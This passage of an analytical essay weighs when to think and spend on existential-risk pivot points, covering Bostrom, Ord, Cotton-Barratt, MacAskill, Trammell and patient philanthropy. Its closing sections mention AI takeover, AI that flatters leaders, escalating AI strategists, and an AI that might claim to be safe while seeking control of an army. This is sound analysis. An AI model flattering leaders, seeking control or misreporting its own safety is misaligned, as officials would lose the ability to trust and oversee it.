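Bostrom ended the talk with six suggestions for people who suspect they have missed a crucial consideration. The first, to avoid hasty and especially irrevocable acts, is sensible if the options will still be available later. But in the nanotechnology example, if responsible people wait, irresponsible people may develop the technology first, so whether to wait is one of the questions they still have to settle.

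He also recommended more analysis, which was why he worked on the subject. More analysis will help if conclusions keep reversing because the work with new tools is unfinished, but if larger and larger considerations keep turning up, it will add to the list without making the answer any firmer.

His third suggestion was to change one's estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to justify. Suppose that a policy looks worth 100, and a new argument implies that it is really worth −100. If one such argument in five later fails, so that the policy is worth 100 after all, the expected value is

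0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 100 = −60

If half of such arguments fail, the expected value is zero. Reasoning this way keeps people from swinging between extremes, but after enough reversals it leaves them with no conclusion, which is very close to cluelessness.

The fourth suggestion addresses uncertainty about morality rather than about consequences. Bostrom imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Suppose someone is 70% confident in utilitarianism and 30% confident that she has special duties to the people around her. If the utilitarian delegates can't tell whether a policy will help or harm the distant future, they have little reason to vote against delegates who know it will help her neighbours.

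His advice to focus more on near-term and convenient objectives leads to the same result. He said that someone who is partly an altruist and partly an egoist might act more on the egoistic part until their altruistic conclusions stop changing. This is a workable answer to cluelessness, but a person who follows it consistently may end up doing little for the long-run future.

The last suggestion was to improve civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, with more emphasis on using powers well than on gaining them. The secretary's mailing list gives her colleagues a little more power but no more wisdom, so on this view it is much less clearly good than something that helps people notice their mistakes. Of the six suggestions, this one best answers the problem of cluelessness, because wiser successors could correct many of our errors, whichever direction we erred in. It still assumes that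 people can recognise what makes a civilisation wiser and that these successors will arrive before the pivot. Bostrom thought the suggestion a reasonable guess, but admitted that another crucial consideration might show it was the wrong thing to do.

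## How early thinking could have a large effect

Bostrom's talk left open how much it helps to think about a pivot point early. Toby Ord had addressed a version of that question six days before, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He asks how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it, and describes one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting soon.

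Nearsightedness is the effect that favours waiting. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another danger mattered more, that she had studied the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that policy would have achieved more. Ord thinks she left too much to luck, though he doesn't blame her for failing to foresee the future.

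Course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth all favour an early start. Course setting is work that changes the direction of later work, so the sooner it happens, the more work it affects. Self-improvement is anything that makes a person or an organisation lastingly more capable. A university degree, for example, is more useful at the start of a career than near the end. Growth is work that brings in more people or money later. Serial depth is the number of steps that people have to take one after another, as builders must finish each storey of a skyscraper before they start the next.

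Ord thinks it "quite plausible" that specific research on a risk, done in 2014, would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thinks it equally plausible that work on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. He doesn't quite say that both figures are relative to later research, but if they are, an early hour spent finding a better direction is worth more than a hundred early hours of specific research. He offers these as rough judgements and suggests that quantitative models might improve on them.

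### How far an hour can grow

Money invested at a few per cent a year after inflation buys twice as much labour two or three decades later, which is far short of ten times. Recruitment does better, and Ord thinks an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of later work. That would require a movement to grow by 14% to 20% every year for the 25 to 35 years he had in mind. He expected such growth only until the movement had reached most of the people who were easy to persuade, and he warned that growing fast could change its values or make it more likely to collapse. A hundredfold return is therefore optimistic, but a tenfold return over the same period needs growth of only 7% to 10% a year.

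Serial depth could give the case for early thinking a premise it otherwise lacks, that the work can't be hurried. If a problem takes eight steps of two years each, and they must be done in order, somebody has to start 16 years before the deadline, however many people join later. But Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead, and someone who starts decades ahead may take the first few steps towards the wrong goal.

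### Redirecting a small field

Setting a growing field's course early can save less work than one might expect. Suppose a field does 100 person-years of work in its first year and grows by 10% annually, for a total of about 5,730 person-years over 20 years. If everyone in it starts on the wrong problem and switches to the right one after five years, the field wastes about 610 person-years. That is only about 11% of the total, because the field was small in those years. Faster-growing fields lose a smaller share of their work to the same delay. At 25% annual growth, the share would be just 2.4%.

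Someone who finds the mistake may do an enormous amount of good with a few months' thought. But finding it five years later would do nearly as much good, so starting early would make the work ten times as valuable only if it brought some other advantage.

One possible advantage of acting early is that a small field takes less work to redirect. If each researcher needs half a year of retraining, the switch takes 50 person-years at the start and about 81 after five years. Each person-year of retraining redirects about 115 person-years of research at the start and 64 after five years. Acting early is then about 1.8 times as effective per person-year of retraining, which is a worthwhile gain but less than tenfold.

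Habits can make a much larger difference. Suppose a good argument has a 50% chance of redirecting the field at the start but only a 5% chance after five years, because by then researchers have built careers and university courses around the original problem. The expected amount of redirected work falls from about 2,860 person-years to about 260, an elevenfold drop. Ord's figure is therefore reasonable for fields that quickly become this hard to redirect.

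Engineering provides some evidence that early thinking can have a large effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) cites an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. It also points out that engineers designed many of the first Internet protocols without security in mind, and that adding safety features late is sometimes infeasible. But "early" here may mean the first two years of an eight-year project, which is very different from twenty years before the project begins.

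Hardening habits also preserve mistakes, and the person who sets the course early can't see further ahead than anyone else. Suppose she has a 60% chance of being right about which problem matters at the start and an 80% chance after five years, and that when she is wrong she moves people off the right problem. If the field always follows her, waiting is much better, because the expected net gain is 20% of 5,730 person-years, or about 1,150, at the start, and 60% of 5,120, or about 3,070, after five years. If the field follows her half the time at the start and one time in twenty later, the gains are about 570 and 150, so speaking up at the start is better. Whether to set a course early therefore depends on whether the field becomes harder to persuade faster than the evidence improves.

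### The next person-year after ten, and after a hundred

Diminishing returns are another reason to expect a lot from early work. Owen Cotton-Barratt spoke at the same 2014 conference as Bostrom about problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Cotton-Barratt treats such a problem as solved once people have put in a certain amount of effort, and as unsolved until then. If the amount required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y*, then

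chance of success with effort *z* = log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

Suppose *x* is one person-year and *y* is a thousand. The chance of success is then a third with ten person-years of work and two-thirds with a hundred, since every tenfold increase adds the same amount. After ten person-years, one more adds about 1.4 percentage points. After a hundred, it adds about 0.14, so an extra person-year adds about ten times as much in the younger field.

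That comparison uses the odds before anyone has started work. A hundred person-years of failed work would rule out the easy possibilities, which makes each remaining one more likely. Once this is taken into account, the next person-year has about a 2.2% chance of success after ten failed person-years and a 0.43% chance after a hundred, so the chance is about five times higher in the first case.

Whole fields seem to behave similarly. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources for science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed the same pattern. He proposes that this happens because a field contains many problems, spread fairly evenly across several orders of magnitude of difficulty, and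 people tend to solve the easier ones first.

Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to break down at the very start of a field, the period that matters most here. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted the first-rate contributors to various fields. Their number rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones. If progress follows the square root of effort, a person-year added after the first ten is worth only about three times as much as one added after the first hundred. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of leading contributors measures progress.

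A bigger problem is that the early researcher may only be doing what somebody else would have done. Cotton-Barratt says extra work should be compared with what would have happened without it. If other people will put in a hundred person-years before anyone needs the answer, an additional one at the beginning raises the total from 100 to 101. The early researcher makes easy discoveries, but her contribution only lets her successors make one more hard one. She provides the full tenfold benefit only if the problem will still have had just about ten person-years of work when the decision is made.

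An early answer can also be worth more because people can use it for longer. Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each month for two years, which adds up to about 21%. A discovery that halves the monthly risk lowers the total to about 11% if it comes at the start, but only to about 17% if it comes after a year. This advantage disappears when all the danger comes at a single moment.

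Returns to effort are logarithmic only if the effort goes to the right problem. If a field has done a hundred person-years of work and ninety were misdirected, the useful total is only ten, and the next well-directed person-year is worth ten times as much as it would be if all hundred had been useful. People in the field may not know that their work is misdirected, because failure could mean either that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. Szilard faced this difficulty for five years. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models someone in this position and finds that the best strategy alternates between new approaches and old ones.

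The amount of routine work also matters. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that includes a repetitive part of known size. If that part takes a thousand units of work, the first hundred have no chance of finishing the task. In the opposite case, a few lines of inquiry are far more promising than the rest. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that progress then has an upper limit. For instance, if each line is half as promising as the one before, all of them together are worth only twice as much as the best one. This would strongly favour early thinkers, provided they can tell which line is best.

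### Whether to pay for analysis first

Bostrom had made a bolder claim in the policy implications of his 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He suggested that perhaps the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risks "today" was to fund analysis of a wide range of them and of possible ways to mitigate them. He didn't estimate what this analysis would cost or how much it would reduce the risk, but he showed that academics had published far fewer papers on existential risk than on less important subjects. He blamed this partly on how new the key concepts were. If returns to research are logarithmic, this neglect is a good reason to expect an additional researcher to achieve a lot.

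Bostrom also calculates that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. But that value is the same however the risk is cut, so it can't show that analysis does more per dollar than, say, tracking asteroids.

Analysis is most valuable when it guides a lot of other spending. Suppose there are ten ways to spend money on reducing existential risk. One cuts the risk by a percentage point for every $100 million, the other nine do nothing, and nobody knows which one works. Spending $100 million on one of them at random cuts the risk by 0.1 points on average. If a $1 million study raises the chance of picking the right one from 10% to 20%, it adds another 0.1 points, as much as a further $100 million spent at random. But if donors have only $1 million to spend on the chosen method, the study adds only as much as another $1 million spent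 at random. Bostrom's claim therefore depends on large-scale funding, which hardly existed in 2013, and on donors following the advice.

History provides no good test of whether early thinking has a large effect. The analysis of mirror life is probably the best example in favour, but nobody knows whether it prevented a catastrophe. Bostrom feared that money meant for reducing existential risk would go to minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods, or to disasters that threaten no permanent loss. He also warned that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression or repression, and that the net result could easily be more existential risk. If the $1 million study lowered the chance of picking the right method to 5%, it would do as much harm as spending $50 million at random would do good.

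General analysis is less neglected in 2026 than it was in 2013, because people have already done much of the easy work of comparing dangers. That weakens one reason for funding it, but donors and governments now have more money that analysis could help them allocate. A study of which AI safety research to fund could easily be worth more today than another ranking of every possible catastrophe.

### Whether Ord's early period has ended

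Ord advised people to put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and to shift towards research on specific risks in later decades. He relied on a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers, the median was 2050.

His decade ended in 2024, but his reasoning depends on how many years remain, not on the specific dates. The table shows how much later work one person-year of recruitment would produce if a movement grew by 20% a year without levelling off.

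| Expected date of human-level AI | Years left | Later person-years from one of recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2040, as seen from 2014 | 26 | about 115 |
| 2050, as seen from 2026 | 24 | about 80 |
| 2040, as seen from 2026 | 14 | about 13 |
| 2031, as seen from 2026 | 5 | about 2.5 |

People who accept the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expect to wait almost as long as Ord did in 2014, so by his reasoning they should still prioritize growth and direction. People who expect such AI in about five years should mostly do direct work, especially since a new recruit may need two or three of those years to become useful. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for them now, because they can experiment on systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones.

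Course setting stays useful past that point. In the field that grew by 10% a year, about 45% of the twenty years' work remained after year fifteen. A large field with a near deadline can still gain a lot from changing direction, if its members are willing to.

Nobody knows the date, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this uncertainty favours doing more direct work early than Ord's scheme implies. Many people will have a chance to prepare for AI that arrives in fifty years, but only those working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon. He defined "soon" as within two decades, which means by 2035, and "later" as the fifty years after that. If extra work doesn't affect how much other people do, the value of work on the soon problem relative to the later one is the product of three ratios:

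(probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work the later problem will get ÷ total work the soon problem will get)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. The researchers thought AI was more than four times as likely to arrive late as early, but by this model an extra unit of direct work was still about three times as valuable if it assumed an early arrival. Their estimates varied widely, however, and the product ranges from about 0.12 using the lowest ones to about 150 using the highest.

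In Cotton-Barratt's other model, work attracts more work, so adding 1% to a field's past total also adds 1% to its final total. This replaces the last two ratios with one, the past work on the later problem divided by the past work on the soon problem, which had a median estimate of 3. The product is then 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon problem. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and tentatively concluded that people were neglecting the possibility that AI would come soon.

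Newer forecasts could reverse the second result. If the later problem has still had three times as much work as the soon one, the soon problem is the better one to work on when it is at least a third as likely as the later one. That means a 25% chance that AI arrives by 2035, assuming it arrives by 2085, compared with the 18% implied by the 2015 estimates. Many people now put the chance above 25%. But researchers have probably also shifted much of their effort to systems like today's. If the soon problem has now had twice as much work as the later one, its probability would have to exceed 67% for it to be the better choice. So someone who thinks AI will probably come soon could still find that work on the later problem is the most neglected.

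For people who expect advanced AI very soon, the question of timing is about months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company whose AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path. Because its computing power doubles every six months, starting that path a year late requires only an eighth of its computers instead of half, which leaves many more for safety. If the company puts all the spare computing power into safety, the risk falls to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which the policy's guarantees hold.

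Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The model includes both sides of Ord's argument, since safety knowledge gained early protects every later system, but researchers may learn more from later systems. It also includes a kind of serial depth, because the company must halve the danger almost six times to keep the monthly risk below the scenario's ceiling. If each halving takes about three months even with every computer on the task, the work takes at least about 17 months, so a company that waited until the last year would be too late.

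Ord had other dangers in mind besides AI. He thought the 22nd century quite plausibly held more existential risk than the 21st, and people in 2026 are further from most of that risk than he was from human-level AI in 2014. He also accepted doing some specific research early, to find out whether a danger is credible, to win the respect of other academics, or to give a movement a concrete focus.

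## Whether to leave the question to better-informed successors

The two halves of Bostrom's suggestion seem to support different courses of action. If a pivot point is close, people should prepare for it now. But if people are only beginning to be able to think about pivot points, later generations should understand them better, and it may be wiser to save money and leave the choice to those generations.

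MacAskill has a general argument for leaving the question to better-informed successors. He says people in comparable positions have become more influential over time, mainly because they have known more and had better opportunities. Both will probably keep improving, so the people who could inherit our resources should be more influential than we are. Unlike his base-rate argument, this one doesn't depend on anyone's starting probabilities.

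MacAskill asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have tried to do good with her money or passed it on to us. She would have believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium and that piles of straw produced mice. She wouldn't have known that asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened humanity, and she could have done nothing about them. He gives most weight to her moral beliefs. She would have thought slavery natural and the torture of heretics right, so she might have tried to improve the long-run future by making sure that heresy never came back.

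MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, because people could already know about some risks from new technology. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. MacAskill also lists things that people still don't know, such as how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, whether civilisation would recover from a collapse, and how to weigh a tiny probability of enormous value.

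MacAskill thinks two of Parfit's views are in tension. Parfit believed that we live at the hinge of history, but he also wrote that ethics without religion is at a very early stage and that it isn't irrational to have high hopes for it. If later generations discover that we are badly wrong about morality, they will be able to use resources much better than we can. MacAskill adds that our best efforts might even be doing harm.

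The tension is real for MacAskill's version of the hinge claim, which counts a person's knowledge as part of her influence. It is weaker for Parfit's version. Parfit thought the next few centuries were dangerous, and people in 2500 may be wiser but still unable to undo a catastrophe that happened in 2100. The inductive argument supports the claim that successors will choose better, but it doesn't show that they will still be able to act on the question.

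The woman in 1600 could rely on her successors getting that chance. Existential risk before 1945 was very small and came almost entirely from nature, so there was very little danger in waiting three centuries. If Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk over the next hundred years is right, waiting is much more dangerous now.

Mogensen also doubts that there is a trend of rising influence to extrapolate. MacAskill compares the present with several earlier dates, but gives little evidence that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1300. MacAskill's evidence is mostly that people today are unusual, and one large increase is a poor basis for predicting another.

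### When waiting is better

One can write down what waiting has to achieve. Suppose a group has money to spend on a pivot. It has a probability q₀ of choosing the right use for the money now, and its successors will have a probability q₁. The right use does one unit of good for each unit of money and the wrong use does nothing. If the group waits, the money multiplies by R, but there is a probability h that the pivot passes first and the money becomes useless. Spending now is worth q₀, so waiting is better when

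(1 − h) × q₁ × R > q₀

or, put another way, when h is below 1 − q₀ ÷ (q₁ × R).

In MacAskill's example, the chance of choosing well is 60% now and 80% later. If the money keeps its value, waiting is better unless h, the chance that the pivot passes first, exceeds 25%. If the money doubles, the break-even h rises to 62.5%. The table gives break-even values for some other cases.

| Chance of choosing rightly, now and later | Money keeps its value | Money doubles | Money grows tenfold |
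|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 80% | 6% | 53% | 91% |
| 60% and 80% | 25% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| 40% and 80% | 50% | 75% | 95% |

A large R matters more than anything else in the formula. In an 80,000 Hours podcast on "patient philanthropy", Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interview Philip Trammell, the economist whose model MacAskill uses. Trammell points out that American shares have returned over 7% a year for a century. At that rate, money roughly doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years. Waiting would then be better even if the pivot had a 99.9% chance of passing first.

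There are good reasons to use a much smaller R. By MacAskill's figures, money that earns 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, but if the world economy grows by 4% a year, the fund's share of it grows only sevenfold. A fund meant to influence governments may need a larger share of the world's money, in which case seven is the better figure. The price of doing good may also rise. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which defends saving, concedes that no simple model or finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

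A fund may also be lost or end up serving the wrong ends. Wars and revolutions destroy foundations, and trustees drift from the founder's aims. Keeping to those aims can be just as bad. Wiblin and colleagues give the example of the Rhodes Scholarships, whose original charter limited them to white Christian men. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year for fifty years, with a 2% chance each year of being lost or captured, while the cost of reducing a given amount of risk triples. Its money grows 11.5-fold, but R is only about 1.4, and the break-even h is 46%.

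In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people now and has them invest it in a fund that grows by 7% a year. If the recipients can earn the same return as the donor, investment growth is no reason for the donor to keep the money. This objection is stronger against saving for the poor than against saving for a pivot point, because nobody can give money today to the officials who will face a decision in 2060.

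The condition assumes that a wrong choice only wastes the money. If a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, each unit of money is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, if spent now and 0.6 if successors spend it. The break-even h then rises from 25% to 67%, even if the money doesn't grow. People who fear doing harm therefore have a much stronger reason to wait.

It also assumes that twice the money does twice the good. If twice the money does only 20% more good, the break-even h for a fund that doubles falls from 62.5% to 37.5%.

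The most doubtful assumption is that nobody can change h. People who work on a pivot often try to delay it, for example by negotiating a pause in some line of research, and this gives wiser people more time to arrive. If h is 50% and the fund will double, waiting is worth 0.8 and spending now is worth 0.6. But if spending a tenth of the fund on delay would cut h to 40%, doing that and saving the rest is worth 0.86.

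Waiting shouldn't go on forever. MacAskill notes that the growth of knowledge must eventually slow, and that each generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence. Suppose the chance of choosing wrongly starts at 40% and halves every fifty years, the pivot has a 10% chance of passing in each of those periods, and the money doesn't grow. The group should wait a century and then spend, because waiting another fifty years would raise its chance of choosing rightly only from 90% to 95%, with a 10% risk of missing the pivot.

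### How fast to spend a fund

A philanthropist doesn't have to choose between spending everything and saving everything. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, asks how much to spend on present projects and how much to invest when interest rates and the cost of doing good may both change. The simplest case has a well-known solution, which *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928. The share of the fund to spend each year is

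(rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ

Here r is the interest rate, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value, as it did for consumption in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The discount rate, δ, measures how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. An altruist who cares equally about all generations still needs some discount rate, because the chance to do good may end. MacAskill says that the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in belongs in this term, so δ functions much like h.

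The table shows the share to spend each year if the interest rate is 5%.

| Yearly risk that the opportunity ends | Returns diminish slowly (γ = 0.5) | γ = 1 | Returns diminish fast (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no best rate; waiting longer always looks better | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |

With γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, the fund grows by 4% a year even after spending. In a century it would be about 55 times as large, but there is only a 37% chance that the opportunity would still exist. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is 10% should spend the fund faster than it grows. People therefore need to estimate how near the pivot is before they can use the rule to decide whether to be patient.

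In this simple form, the rule also assumes that opportunities are equally good every year. MacAskill's influentialness is a separate factor in Trammell's model and would raise spending in years when money can have an unusually large effect. A larger problem is that δ is fixed, as h was, although somebody trying to prevent an existential catastrophe wants to spend the money on reducing the risk in δ.

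Whether to wait also depends on what other donors are doing. Trammell's *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2024) models two funders who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. In the equilibrium he focuses on, the less patient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the more patient one pays for everything afterwards. The patient funder thinks the other is already spending too much too early, and so has no reason to add to it. Trammell applied similar reasoning to COVID-19 in March 2020. He thought patient philanthropists should keep saving for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects, because most of the damage from COVID-19 would come within a few years, and governments and other donors were willing to pay.

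A pivot point is that kind of crisis, so a patient fund must be able to recognise one. The model also supports saving only where someone else is funding current work. Hardly anyone was funding research on existential risk when Bostrom gave his talk, so a patient funder who held back then would have left most of that research undone.

### Whether thinking counts as spending

All of this concerns money, and an argument against spending it now may not apply to research. That depends on whether research counts as direct spending or as investment, a distinction Mogensen found unclear. He thinks it would be odd to count time spent recruiting altruists as investment but not money spent on it, or to leave out work that gives existing altruists more power.

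Research meant to help someone choose better later can reasonably be counted as investment. MacAskill himself calculates the value of such research. If the right choice is worth one unit, evidence that raises the chance of making it from 60% to 80% is worth up to 0.2 units. On this reading, his argument for waiting is partly an argument for research, since someone who waits should want to know more by the time they act.

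Successors will know more only if someone does the research in the meantime. In physics and medicine, many people will do it whatever altruists decide. In a field with a few dozen researchers, the altruists deciding whether to wait may be most of the people who would do it. If they all save their money and take other jobs, q₁ may be hardly higher than q₀.

Suppose that the fund will double, that h is 25%, and that successors will have a 70% chance of choosing rightly if nobody does any research. Waiting is then worth 1.05. If a tenth of the fund is spent on research that raises the 70% to 80%, waiting is worth 1.08, even though less money is left. The research is worth funding if it raises successors' chance to at least 78%. It isn't worth funding if they would have reached 80% anyway, or if, as we might expect from Ord's point about nearsightedness, it concerns a version of the problem that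 never arises.

Money can also be saved for later in a way that thinking can't. A philanthropist can leave a million dollars in a fund for thirty years, but the closest a philosopher can come to saving a year of her thinking is to take a better-paid job and save the extra salary. That money will later pay for someone else's thinking, which may be cheaper or better, but it can't make up for a late start on research whose steps must be done in order over thirty years.

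Mogensen has a further objection, which applies even if the line between spending and investing is clear. MacAskill shows only that direct spending has become more valuable, but to decide whether to save, people need to know how the gap between the value of spending and the value of investing has changed. Suppose each did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today. The value of direct spending has risen a hundredfold, but there is no reason to prefer one over the other at either date.

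MacAskill also leaves out most of what people in the past could do by influencing later generations. Mogensen points out that people in 1600 could affect us, but we can't affect them. If a scholar in 1600 helped to spread the experimental method, MacAskill counts the effect of her work as the greater influence of later generations. People who study pivot points now may be in a similar position.

### Leaving the thinking to AI

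The better-informed successors may be machines, and may arrive within a decade or two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a sceptic's argument that people should therefore prepare only by working on how to give AI the right goals. On this view, no other preparation will matter if a superintelligence with bad goals takes over, and people can ask one with good goals to solve everything else.

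The condition for waiting largely favours the sceptic. If AI advisers would choose rightly 95% of the time and people 60% of the time, people should wait unless the chance that the decision comes before the advisers are available is above 37%, even if their money doesn't grow. Early work may also save very little time. If a hundred people spend ten years on a question, and AI systems could later do the same thousand person-years of work in a month, the early work brings the answer forward by a month. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for problems such as searching by hand for new drugs, where AI will soon far exceed whatever people do now.

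MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly reply that some challenges come too early to leave to successors. AI may be able to flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it can help anyone deal with them. People may also use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, since a takeover is easier with the help of people who already have some power. After such a takeover, nobody else could ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the people who seized power would control it.

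In other cases, the opportunity to deal with a challenge comes well before the challenge itself. The norms countries are now setting on autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and noted that the last major one had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. An agreement made before anyone understands what is at stake could still be in force when companies start mining asteroids.

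Some preparations take years. Governments need time to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligence may not speed up the negotiations much. Ministers and chief executives usually hold their posts for several years, so the people who will make these decisions may already be in office, and they will have to rely on what they have learned about AI by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI having automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look too small to justify acting.

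People also lose the ability to bargain if they wait. In the earlier example, the United States and China can agree to share the benefits of superintelligence only while neither knows who will win. Within a country, almost everyone might agree today that no small group should be able to take over the government, as Americans might, but those who later come close to doing so will resist any such rule. Similarly, machine-learning researchers could jointly refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but this threat will have little effect once AI can do their jobs.

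People may not get good advice from AI, or may not take it. Security and procurement rules often prevent officials in sensitive posts from using the best models. Leaders already pass over impartial experts for advisers who are loyal or share their ideology, and might prefer an AI that flatters them. Companies are deciding now how their models should behave in such cases, including what an AI should do if a president gives an order that may break the constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour collecting data and writing well-defined questions in advance. Getting useful advice a few months earlier could matter a great deal if everything else is moving fast.

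They would leave some subjects for later, including nanotechnology and technology for changing people's preferences, though they want a few people to develop expertise in both. Nanotechnology was Bostrom's main example of a deliberation ladder in 2014. Someone who had spent the twelve years since then trying to reach a final conclusion about it might now have to leave the question to an AI.

Most of these exceptions are reasons to act early rather than to think early, though somebody has to work out what a treaty should contain before governments can sign it. They support research on decisions that will be made before good AI advice is available. They give much less support to early work on the value of future generations or on infinite ethics, unless a decision in the next few years depends on it.

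### What people can ask AI now

People could use AI for strategic research well before anyone builds superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help significantly with questions like their own before an intelligence explosion is over. Forethought's *Design sketches* argues that people are approaching advanced AI with very little understanding of the "key branch points" ahead, and that AI progress may become too fast for them to follow. It proposes tools to improve their understanding, which, according to Forethought's short summary, would include forecasts shown alongside whatever a person is reading, scenario planning on request, and automated analysis of public information about what politicians and companies are doing.

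The difficulty with these proposals is knowing when to trust the results. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,417 questions about events whose outcomes are already known. AI agents answer them from a fixed collection of 15 million documents, so researchers can repeat the test under the same conditions and read the agents' reasoning. The test can detect a difference of 0.004 in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. That is about the difference between forecasting a 70% chance and a 70.7% chance of an event that then happens.

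A test this fine can show which agent forecasts better on questions that people can already check. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a good record on such questions will lead people to trust AI on questions they can't check. That trust would be reasonable if both kinds of question needed the same skills. But Bostrom's first explanation for the repeated reversals was that nobody gets feedback about the very long run, and AI systems don't get it either. An agent with an excellent record of forecasting elections a year ahead may still be no better than a person at judging which of two treaties makes a permanent dictatorship less likely in 2060.

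AI advisers could also make a crisis harder to manage. *AI as Strategist* (2026), a study by RAND researchers, describes experiments suggesting that AI agents could make dozens of strategic moves a day. Even models aware of the danger of escalation could be drawn into exchanges that spiralled towards conflict. The researchers warn that human decision-makers may become helpless onlookers. A president who planned to ask an AI for advice in such a crisis might find that other countries' systems had already responded to her first three moves.

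If a government asks an AI whether AI systems are safe enough to run its army, the AI has a stake in the answer. A trustworthy system and one seeking control of the army might both say yes. Officials need another way to tell them apart, and people have to develop it before officials can rely on the answer.
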